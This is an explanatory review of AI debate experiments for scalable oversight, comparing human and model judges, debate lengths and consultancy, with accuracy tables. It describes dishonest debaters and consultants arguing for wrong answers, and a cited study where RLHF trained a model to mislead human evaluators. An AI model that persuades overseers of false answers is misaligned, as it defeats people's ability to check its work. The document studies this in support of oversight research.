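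Parrish and colleagues hired 32 judges who had not read the stories through the freelancing site Upwork. In a pilot, the judges evaluated each question three times. They made the first two judgments, before and after seeing the counter-arguments, with no time limit and no access to the story. For the third, they had up to five minutes with the story. Parrish and colleagues kept the 16 judges who did best on the third judgment and used the pilot timings to set a five-minute limit per judgment for the main experiment.

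In the main experiment, judges had access to the story throughout. Each judge gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each. In the comparison condition, judges saw the snippets but no arguments or counter-arguments.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. The first bonus scheme made abstaining worthwhile when a judge was less than 60% sure. The judges were more confident than expected, and some said they disliked looking indecisive. Parrish and colleagues then changed the bonuses to make abstaining worthwhile below 75%, and told the judges it was far better to abstain than to be wrong.

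| Incentive to abstain | Shown with the story | Verdict | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct per incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Snippets | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 4.4 |
| Weak | Snippets | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Snippets and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 3.6 |
| Weak | Snippets and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 3.5 |
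| Strong | Snippets | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 4.6 |
| Strong | Snippets | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Snippets and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 4.5 |
| Strong | Snippets and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 4.9 |

After the counter-arguments, the share of correct verdicts fell from 72.8% to 72.2% under the weak incentive and rose from 60.6% to 64.7% under the strong incentive. Judges who saw only snippets also improved, from 63.3% to 66.7%, without any counter-arguments. A second look at the question, with more time and any new snippets, could therefore account for 3.4 of the 4.1 points gained under the strong incentive. That would leave a gain of 0.7 points for the counter-arguments, compared with a loss of 0.6 points under the weak incentive.

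Under the strong incentive, correct verdicts rose by exactly as much as abstentions fell, while incorrect verdicts stayed at 13.3%, so this rise also did not come from correcting mistakes. Some judges may have switched from wrong to right, but if so, as many others ended up wrong.

Parrish and colleagues tested whether judges' accuracy depended on seeing arguments, on whether the verdict was their first or second, or on which bonus scheme applied. When abstentions were excluded, none of these factors had a significant effect, alone or in combination.

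The arguments may have made judges' confidence somewhat less reliable. Under the weak incentive, judges who saw arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than those who saw only snippets. Under the strong incentive, they were slightly less often confidently wrong. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake. However, the strong incentive came later in the experiment, when the judges had more practice and new instructions, so the stakes may not explain the change.

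### Time and access to the story

The 55 judges in the single-turn pilot started with 60 seconds per question. Several said this was too short to read the arguments, so Parrish and colleagues allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions in the next round and 120 seconds for half in the round after that. The extra time barely changed accuracy. The small gains were largest for judges who saw only the story, which suggests that people used the time to search the text rather than to weigh the arguments.

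In the main single-turn experiment, most judges submitted their answers before the 90-second limit, and those who spent longer were not significantly more accurate. A slightly longer limit would therefore probably not have changed the result. The pilot does not show what effect much more time would have, since 120 seconds is only a tenth of the time needed to read a story. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that people may have rushed at 120 seconds as they did at 60.

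The two-turn judges had five minutes for each of their two judgments, which gave them a much better chance of finding the answer themselves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, estimate that a QuALITY story ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so a judge who used all ten minutes could read between a third and two thirds of it, or search it for key words.

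A time limit also handicaps some people far more than others. Bowman and colleagues asked five people to answer four-option QuALITY questions in five minutes each, without help. One got 89% right and the others averaged 49%. They left the fast reader out of their main results because the limit hardly created a gap in knowledge for that person. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues instead selected the judges who did best with the story open, who may have needed the debaters least.

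Judges who saw only the snippets were right 81% to 83% of the time when they chose an answer rather than abstaining. The practical ceiling was about 90%, so the arguments had little room to improve accuracy.

An assistant can still help people answer more accurately when they have the story open and a short deadline. Bowman and colleagues let their participants question an AI chat assistant that had the story in its context. With the same five-minute limit, average accuracy rose from 48.6% without the assistant to 76.8% with it. The assistant scored 59.2% when it answered alone, so the participants were not simply copying its answers.

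That experiment had only four participants after the exclusion, and they saw the right answer after each question, which let them learn which tactics worked. Its baseline was also lower, with four options and no snippets. But the way participants used the assistant fits the single-turn results. They asked it for quotations, or searched the story for unusual words from its replies, and then checked its claims against the text. Hurried readers needed help finding the right lines, and in Parrish and colleagues' experiments the snippets already provided those lines to judges who saw no arguments.

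A few extra minutes do not reliably protect judges from persuasive wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to assess a model's answers, including answers to QuALITY questions. RLHF training made the model more convincing but no better at answering the questions, and the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1%. The judges heard from only one side, so the study does not show whether an opponent could have reduced these errors.

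Debaters can know more than the judge even when no text is hidden from the judge. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments had no privileged source but knew more about the topics than the human judges, who still became more accurate. In Parrish and colleagues' studies, by contrast, the judges could look for the answer themselves while the debaters argued about it.

### Why one counter-argument may not have been enough

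Parrish and colleagues selected only 16 judges for the two-turn study, and the degrees of freedom in their analysis imply that it included just 13. If the change in accuracy after the counter-arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average change would extend almost 5 points in each direction. The study could then easily miss a real gain of 3 or 4 points. The results are therefore evidence against a large benefit from this kind of counter-argument, but they cannot rule out a small one.

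Average accuracy can also hide a benefit that appears only where judges most need it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people discuss difficult two-option questions with a version of GPT-4. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. A gain of 6 points on that quarter of the questions, for example, would add only 1.5 points to the average. The arguments were independent, with no replies, so the result suggests that reading a second side can correct misplaced trust even without a rebuttal.

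The two-turn study also tested a limited form of rebuttal, but its design ruled out any deterrent effect on the openings. Different people wrote the openings and the counter-arguments, and nobody could answer the counter-arguments. For example, the alien-ship debate ended with the accusation that the correct argument was deceptive. A judge who had not read the story had to decide whether this accusation was fair without hearing a defence.

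The judges also could not ask questions, so a judge who had narrowed the dispute to one point, such as whether the story ever mentions bounty hunters, could not ask the writers to address it. Bowman expected single-turn debate to need an extremely careful judge and longer debates to require less care, especially if the judge could steer them.

Michael and colleagues name three differences that might explain why their later experiment succeeded: the debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted to continue, the judges could ask questions, and the story was hidden from the judges. They say the judges in both earlier studies had 90 seconds with the text, but those in the two-turn study had five minutes per judgment. Their point about access to the text is therefore stronger for that study, because its judges could learn even more without the debaters.

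More speeches alone may not help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models, although the judges saw different amounts of material in the two formats.

The type of question may also have limited how much a rebuttal could help. Parrish and colleagues noticed that on factual questions, one answer was plainly false, and the writer defending it had to lie or quote out of context. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers could be partly right and the arguments were more evenly matched. They suspect that these questions make this kind of debate especially difficult.

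Beth Barnes, who had run similar debates about a short story, described the same difficulty in a comment on Bowman's note. People who disagree about what a text implies often cannot say which words gave them their impression, so an opponent has nothing specific to attack. Evidence may also be spread over many quotations that each count for little, and an honest debater then has to estimate how much each one adds and whether some repeat the same evidence. However, Barnes guessed that the main problem in the single-turn study was that the debates were too shallow.

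Paul Christiano replied that he strongly suspected multi-turn debates could handle these questions, though the debates might have to become quite complicated. He wrote that if they could not, it would be a significant update about debate or about human reasoning. Bowman had called the single-turn result only a "very slight update" against debate as a practical method. After the two-turn study, Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with such limits on time and discussion.

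The later experiment by Michael and colleagues changed the length of the exchange, the judge's role and access to the story all at once. It also compared debate with a single consultant, whereas Parrish and colleagues had compared debate with well-chosen quotations and no arguments.

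## Debates that continue until a human judge is satisfied

Michael and colleagues let the judge decide how long each debate lasted. Judges could not see the story, so they had to get any further evidence from the debaters. The researchers recruited 19 people at New York University, who served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve of them were undergraduates on the university's debate team.

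### How a debate runs and ends

The judge reads the question and the two answers, then assigns each answer a probability of being correct. The two debaters write their opening statements simultaneously. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B speak in turn. On each turn the judge updates the probabilities, asks questions or demands particular evidence, and decides whether to accept a penalty for another round or end the debate. The debaters can see the probabilities, so they know who is ahead. The judge sees neither debater's speech until both are ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

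In pilot debates, Michael and colleagues had debaters take turns until both agreed to stop. This resembles the rule Irving and colleagues proposed, under which a debate ends when one side has nothing more to say. The pilot rule worked badly. Debaters repeated arguments because they couldn't tell whether they had answered a point well enough, and nobody addressed the judges' basic confusions. Honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how clear the case was to a judge who had not read the story.

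A judge who could continue for free might go on until the debaters had quoted everything. With at most 500 characters of quotation per round, that would take about 55 rounds for an average story. Michael and colleagues therefore charged for each extension. The judge's score is

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, but they competed for the best average on a leaderboard.

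Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge assigned to that debater's answer, with no penalty for length. A length penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

### When another round is worth its cost

Suppose a judge is 70% sure of one answer. A judge who stops now scores −0.51 if that answer is right and −1.74 if it is wrong. The average, weighted by the judge's own probabilities, is −0.88.

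| The judge's choice at 70% | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Stop now | −0.88 |
| Continue, expecting to move to 90% or 10% | −0.52 |
| Continue, expecting to move to 75% or 65% | −0.92 |

The judge's possible confidence levels after a round must average 70%, weighted by their probabilities, because a judge who expected to become more confident should already be more confident. In the second row, the judge has a three-in-four chance of reaching 90% and a one-in-four chance of falling to 10%. Either way, the judge becomes 90% sure of one answer, which improves the expected score by 0.41 before the 0.05 deduction for the round. In the third row, the two results are equally likely and the improvement is only 0.01. If the judge is equally likely to move up or down by the same amount, the improvement makes up for the deduction once that amount reaches about 12 percentage points.

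A round is most valuable when it might change the judge's mind. A rebuttal that can only make a fairly confident judge slightly more confident isn't worth 0.05.

Michael and colleagues chose this penalty partly because a judge at 90% would gain by continuing even if confidence rose by only two points. That is correct if the rise is certain, but a judge certain of reaching 92% should already be at 92%. A well-calibrated judge at 90% would gain from another round only if it could move the estimate by about 7.5 points in either direction. The penalty therefore gave judges more reason to stop than the researchers' calculation implies.

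### Accuracy and rounds

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Judges were more accurate with two human debaters than with one human consultant (p = 0.04), and they needed fewer rounds. The reduction in text was smaller because debaters used more of their allowance. The averages imply about 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy.

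The bits in the table are the rise in log₂(*p*) between the judge's first and last estimates, divided by the number of rounds. In human debates, the average gain per round was 0.09 bits, compared with a penalty of 0.05. This average includes the openings, so it doesn't show that the second or third round gained more than the penalty. In the other three settings, the average judge would have scored better by giving each answer 50% at the start and stopping.

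Judges were about as accurate after GPT-4 debates as after GPT-4 consultancy, and neither result differed significantly from the corresponding result with human experts. A judge can be right 78% of the time and still gain no bits on average, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. GPT-4's debates were long but repetitive, with 35% of the material its debaters quoted repeating earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

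An example question from Michael and colleagues shows what the extra rounds contained. In a spy story, an agent called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

After the human debaters' openings, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of only 30%, complaining that the honest debater had not mentioned arms. In the second round, the honest debater pointed out that the opening quotation did mention them, and that the other side had proved the sale but not the reason for it. The judge admitted the oversight and raised the probability to 60%. In the third round, the honest debater quoted Pashkov leaving the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge raised it to 99%. The two extra rounds added a penalty of 0.1 and raised log₂(*p*) by 1.72.

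A human consultant argued for the wrong answer to the same question for eleven rounds. The consultant quoted Pashkov pocketing the invoice but never revealed where he left it. The judge suspected that something was missing but still ended 60% confident in the wrong answer. Two GPT-4 debaters argued for seven rounds, quoting the same line in most of their speeches, until the judge called the debate "circular" and stopped, 65% confident in the correct answer.

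### Judges who stop too early

Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 human debates, which leaves about 24 mistakes. Michael and colleagues read the debates that were judged incorrectly and tagged the causes, often more than one per debate. In 25% of them (about six debates), the judge had stopped after a single round, and in another 8% (about two), the judge had stopped immediately after switching to the other answer.

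In one of the six, the question was whether a character called Robert has any feelings about killing a man or acts entirely on cold logic. The honest debater quoted a tear running down Robert's cheek. The judge found this argument weak, predicted that there was "likely to be no follow up", and ended the debate at 70% for cold logic before anyone had to explain the tear.

Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the openings and whenever the judge changes their mind, or rewarding judges more for correct verdicts. If such a change had corrected all eight mistakes, accuracy would have risen to about 90%. But judges who were already right would also have had to go through the extra round, which might have misled some of them.

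The six mistakes don't show that one-round debates were especially risky, because that also depends on how many one-round debates ended with the right verdict. If 38 of the 154 debates lasted one round, six mistakes would be an error rate of 16%, the same as for all the debates together.

Overconfidence may have encouraged early stopping. When judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. A judge at 95% can expect to gain at most 0.29 from further rounds, even if they settle the question completely. For a judge who is actually 88% likely to be right, the maximum is 0.53. Michael and colleagues also note that judging another round took time and effort, which the score didn't include.

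Extra rounds alone could not have fixed every mistake. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made.

### Why the chance of a reply might deter lies

In a debate of fixed length, the debaters know which round is the last, and a lie told in that round will go unanswered. If the judge can always continue the debate, a debater cannot count on having the last word. Michael and colleagues suggest that this may have led debaters to lie less than in the 2022 studies.

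The debaters' scoring rule heavily penalizes exposed lies. Suppose a dishonest debater can keep the judge's confidence in its answer at 50% with a cautious argument. A lie would raise that confidence to 70% if it went unanswered, but lower it to 10% if the opponent exposed it. Compared with the cautious argument, an unanswered lie gains the debater 0.49 points and an exposed one loses it 2.32, so lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds about 17%. If the opponent can expose the lie half the time, the judge has to continue the debate in at least 35% of cases to deter it.

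The option to continue therefore doesn't deter lying if judges rarely use it. A judge who stops as soon as one side looks convincing rewards lies that convince quickly. The debaters in this experiment could also see the judge's probabilities and guess when the debate was about to end. Guaranteeing another round whenever the judge changes their mind would make it riskier to win them over with a lie.

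Michael and colleagues did not separately test whether the prospect of a reply deters false claims. That would require comparing debaters who know that a debate will end after a certain round with debaters who don't, and counting the false claims in speeches written before any reply. A norm against lying did develop in their debates. Judges usually turned strongly against debaters they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. But at least one honest debater lied deliberately, believing it would help. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, the first speech improved when training included a reply to the critique. They treat this as tentative evidence that extra turns help.

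### How strong the evidence is

The judges chose how long to continue, so the experiment cannot show what an additional round does to accuracy. They probably stopped early on easy questions and continued on hard ones, so accuracy could be lower in longer debates even if every round helped. A future experiment could separate the effect of an extra round from that of question difficulty by waiting until a judge asks to stop, then randomly either ending the debate or running one more round.

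Comparing the 84% with the 2022 null results also doesn't isolate the value of rebuttal, because the length of the debates wasn't the only thing that had changed. The timing also complicates the comparison between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the participants had changed by then. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the advantage of human debate remained just significant (p = 0.049).

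When the forum user habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared the study on the AI Alignment Forum, one commenter criticized the size of the effect and said the study came close to a negative result. Only one comparison among the four settings had reached significance, at p = 0.04, and the commenter could not tell whether the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. The commenter had not been optimistic about debate, but had still expected a larger effect.

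One of the researchers replied that the team had expected a difference between human debate and human consultancy from the start and had made it their main comparison. The team had not corrected for multiple tests. The researcher wished they had more data, but each debate took about two person-hours, even though the judges lacked only a story that takes half an hour to read. Another researcher attributed many of the mistakes to careless judging. The two most accurate judges, both researchers on the project, were right in all 36 human debates they judged.

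The planned comparison addresses part of the criticism, but its estimate is imprecise. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. The perfect record of two people who helped design the experiment is weak evidence of what ordinary judges would achieve.

habryka raised a different puzzle. A dishonest consultant could refuse to answer anything, which should leave the judge guessing and wrong half the time, yet dishonest human consultants fooled judges in only 40% of cases. Refusal would probably not work so well in practice, since an honest consultant has no reason to stay silent and a judge would notice.

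### Three fixed rounds, with and without questions

Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates of exactly three rounds on the same kind of hidden story. They considered this the minimum for real interaction, since a debater can criticise the opponent in the second round and defend against criticism in the third. They also wanted to keep judges from stopping too early, as judges in the earlier experiment had. Both debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second model picked the most persuasive.

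In Khan and colleagues' study, the debaters were AI models and the debates were not open-ended. Twenty-one human judges worked through 47 questions and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. High accuracy therefore requires neither open-ended debate nor human debaters. Michael and colleagues found a null result with GPT-4, but Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected its most persuasive speeches. Human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated.

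Khan and colleagues also tested whether it helps to let judges take part. In static debates, the judge read a finished transcript. In interactive debates, the judge could write a comment or question to both debaters after each round. Accuracy was the same in both. They found this surprising because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

Their analysis of the mistakes offers an explanation. The honest debater chose poor quotations in 67% of the mistaken debates and didn't answer the opponent adequately in 26%. Unanswered questions from the judge contributed to only 5%, although that figure includes static debates, where judges couldn't ask questions. A judge's question helps little if the honest debater can't find the passage that answers it.

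Questions may help more when the debaters are better at finding evidence. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge asked the dishonest debater for a longer quotation. It included the passage in which Pashkov takes the invoice, which supported the honest side. But the result makes it less likely that judges' questions alone explain why debate worked in 2023 and not in 2022.

Sixteen human judges responded to a survey after one of the preliminary experiments. None said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with model judges.

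Extra rounds might be most useful in debates that leave judges unsure. When Khan and colleagues set aside static debates in which the judge's confidence was below 75%, accuracy on the remaining 65% of debates was 94%. This implies an accuracy of about 77% on the debates they set aside. Extending only those debates would take far less work than extending all of them, but Khan and colleagues did not test this.

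Another option is to add judges. Combining up to six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to as much as 98%. Khan and colleagues leave open whether this works by cancelling out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. If it mainly cancels out the judges' mistakes, the debates already contained enough evidence and another round would add little.

### Judges who begin with an opinion

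Judges of hidden-text debates start with almost no view of the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead studied judges who already had beliefs about the topic. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them in every round.

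Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage was clearest among judges with mainstream beliefs, who were right 71.1% of the time after debate and about 56% after consultancy. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics was not significant.

Rahman and colleagues found that, for judges with mainstream beliefs, debate corrected about 43% of their wrong answers and consultancy about 42%. But consultancy also made 36% of their initially correct answers wrong, compared with 13% for debate. Having someone present to defend the correct answer seems to have protected these judges from being talked out of it. The experiment doesn't show whether rebuttals were needed for this or a second opening statement would have been enough.

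Carro and colleagues also used three rounds, with speeches of at most 100 words, and their judges read finished debates without asking questions. Accuracy rose after debate, as described earlier, but not after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). They tested whether confident judges were more reliable, combining the judges who read a debate alone with those who would later discuss it in a group. Verdicts with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. If debates had ended whenever a judge felt that sure, a quarter of those verdicts would still have been wrong.

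| Source | Length of debate | Judge can ask questions | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Judge decides, 2.7 rounds on average | Yes | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Three rounds | In half of the conditions | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds | Yes | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Three rounds | No | 57.6% | 48.8% |

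Debate scored 9 to 10 points higher than consultancy in all four experiments, whether the judge or the researchers set the length. The experiments used such different questions, debaters and judges that the similar size of debate's lead is partly a coincidence. No experiment randomly assigned human judges to shorter or longer debates.

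## More rounds with model judges

With model judges, researchers can run debates of different lengths on the same question, so the result no longer depends on which debates a judge chose to prolong. Khan and colleagues did this with 400 hidden-text questions from QuALITY and debates of up to six rounds. Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and a preference model again chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each speech.

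Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same through all six rounds. The third round, which gave each side its first chance to answer criticism, did not raise accuracy.

On a smaller set of questions, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time after three-round debates and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself, so it still had room to improve. The extra rounds could have given it some of the missing evidence, but apparently did not.

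Replies may still be useful when accuracy stays the same across rounds, because they could have corrected as many verdicts as they spoiled. A judge that is right 76% of the time gives about 3.2 right verdicts for every wrong one, so replies would have to correct wrong verdicts at about 3.2 times the rate at which they spoil right ones.

Consultancy did improve with more rounds. Its judges had more to gain, since GPT-4-Turbo was right only 54% of the time after three rounds with a consultant, barely above its 48% with no help. They could also ask questions between rounds, whereas the debate judges read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant, and both honest and dishonest consultants did become less persuasive over the rounds. In debate, however, judges became less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo could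 question the debaters after each round.

Having GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debate several times and taking the majority verdict was a better use of computing power than more debate. It raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and three verdicts were enough to get most of that gain.

Khan and colleagues nevertheless used three rounds in all their main experiments. Their reasons, described earlier, concerned the format and the human judges rather than the accuracy of models. Three rounds also let a human judge step in twice.

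### Did the dishonest debater become more persuasive?

Khan and colleagues infer from the flat and falling accuracies that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive to model judges in later rounds. They attribute this to the honest debater's choice of quotations and expect that better quotations would stop the decline.

Some of their evidence is consistent with this. In their error analysis, poor quotations were the most common fault, and honest debaters often repeated old quotations in later rounds instead of finding new ones. In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when debaters supplied only quotations than when they also supplied arguments, because the arguments helped the dishonest side more. A later round that repeats old quotations adds arguments without new evidence, so it is more likely to mislead the judge.

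But that error analysis covers human judges in three-round debates, so it doesn't show that poor quotations caused GPT-3.5-Turbo to decline between round two and round six. Another result suggests that later rounds can favor the honest debater. The preference model that chose among the 16 drafts rated how likely each speech was to persuade the judge. When GPT-4-Turbo did the rating, the dishonest debater's ratings fell from round to round and the honest debater's rose.

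A weak judge can also lose accuracy without the debaters becoming more persuasive. Suppose a judge who is right 76% of the time gets confused by a longer transcript and reverses a random tenth of its verdicts. Its accuracy falls to 70.8%, because it reverses more right verdicts than wrong ones. Khan and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not deliberate effectively as the rounds went on. Such confusion would explain why its accuracy declined while GPT-4-Turbo's held steady, and better quotations might then do little to help the weaker judge. Each round also lengthened the transcript, up to 1,800 words after six, so the test cannot separate the effect of replies from that of length.

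### One round or three on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues took Khan and colleagues' result as a sign that a judge can answer questions about these stories from the opening statements alone, so pointing out flaws in an opponent's argument brings no advantage. They therefore covered nine tasks in their 2024 study, with 128 questions from each. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

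| Type of task | Material | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judge cannot see the source | QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, expert explanations of hard science questions | More accurate, except with Gemma 7B |
| Judge sees everything | General knowledge, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, hard science questions | More accurate with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no significant difference with Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), less accurate with Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
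| Judge sees everything, including images | College-level questions with pictures | No significant difference (p = 0.11); only Gemini Pro 1.5 judged |

These results come from three-round simultaneous debates. Kenton and colleagues then cut the debates to one round, leaving only the opening statements, and found no significant effect on accuracy. This direct comparison of single-turn and multi-round debate covers tasks that depend on quotations as well as reasoning tasks where a rebuttal could expose a faulty step.

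The comparison can rule out a large benefit better than a small one. If judges are right about 70% of the time and their errors in the two conditions are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval with 128 questions extends roughly 11 points either side of the measured difference. Pooling five tasks narrows that to about 5 points. Using the same questions in both conditions would narrow it further, but the comparison could still miss a gain of 2 or 3 points.

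Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, gave the wrong verdict, and their findings suggest why the extra rounds did so little. In 11 of the debates, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge failed to use the rebuttal.

The errors in twelve debates about common misconceptions had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited a reading that favoured its answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly, and in another two, the dishonest debater steered an inattentive judge towards only part of the question. A further reply could help with ambiguity if it clarified what the question meant, but these debates had already run for three rounds.

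Kenton and colleagues suspect that model judges have had little practice weighing two opposed arguments, because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly. Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower accuracy. They guess that a weak judge relied on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate. They call the null result for extra rounds a mildly negative sign for debate, but note that training might teach debaters to make better use of replies. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, extra speeches did help, and a weakened judge benefited more than a standard one. But Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable loss when they removed later speeches from proposer-critic debates without any training.

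The judges in both 2024 studies are several generations out of date. GPT-3.5-Turbo's trouble with long debates is weak evidence about how a current model would handle six rounds. Gemini Pro 1.5 failed to use correct rebuttals, but a judge with better logic might have used them.

### Verdicts before and after three rounds

Carro and colleagues tested newer model judges in October 2026, using the same three-round debates they gave to people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten topics such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Because the number of rounds was fixed and judges gave verdicts only before and after the debate, the results show how the whole debate changed each judge's verdict.

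One of the debates concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned these flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded research and lost interest when supersonic travel proved unviable. In the opening statement, the honest debater describes Concorde's commercial service and argues that it contradicts the false statement. As in the alien-ship debate, the central objection came before anyone had replied.

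Carro and colleagues recorded both verdicts, so we can calculate the exact share of wrong verdicts that debate corrected and the exact share of right verdicts that it made wrong, rather than only minimums.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35.2%) | 4 of 38 (10.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 17 of 162 (10.5%) |
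| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 11 of 171 (6.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 11 of 180 (6.1%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 2 of 168 (1.2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (p = 0.044).

Claude Sonnet 4 and the human judges each changed 10.5% of their correct first verdicts to wrong ones after the debates. People gained 16 points of accuracy and the model lost 6 largely because 59% of people's first verdicts were wrong, compared with 15% of the model's. If Claude Sonnet 4 had corrected its mistakes as readily as people did, it would have fixed about 10 of its 28 errors and still lost 17 right answers, so its accuracy would have fallen from 85% to about 81.5%. The contrast in the study's title, that humans correct their judgments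 and weaker models do not, is therefore due in good part to the judges' different starting accuracy. The human rates are based on small numbers, including only four verdicts that went from right to wrong, and the errors that remain at 85% accuracy may be harder to correct than those at 41%.

Starting accuracy only partly explains how much a judge gains from debate. GPT-5.2 started at almost the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4, but it corrected more than twice as large a share of its errors and abandoned only two right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected an even larger share but gained nothing, because it had few errors to correct and abandoned 11 right answers. For judges this accurate, the benefit of debate depends mainly on whether they keep a right answer through three rounds of argument against it.

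Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in capability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit much from its arguments, and the small open models may have been too weak to use them. GPT-5.2 does not fit this explanation well, since it is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and gained more.

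The small open models all lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, although only Gemma's drop was significant. Much of the loss came from a bias towards whichever argument appeared first.

### Judges with an assigned belief

Since the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, Carro and colleagues also assigned them beliefs. Before asking about American aviation policy, for example, they instructed some judges to believe that supersonic aircraft exist and others to believe that nobody had managed to build a reliable one. They grouped human judges by the beliefs they already held.

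| Judge | Accuracy with a true general belief, before and after | Accuracy with a false general belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People (own beliefs) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
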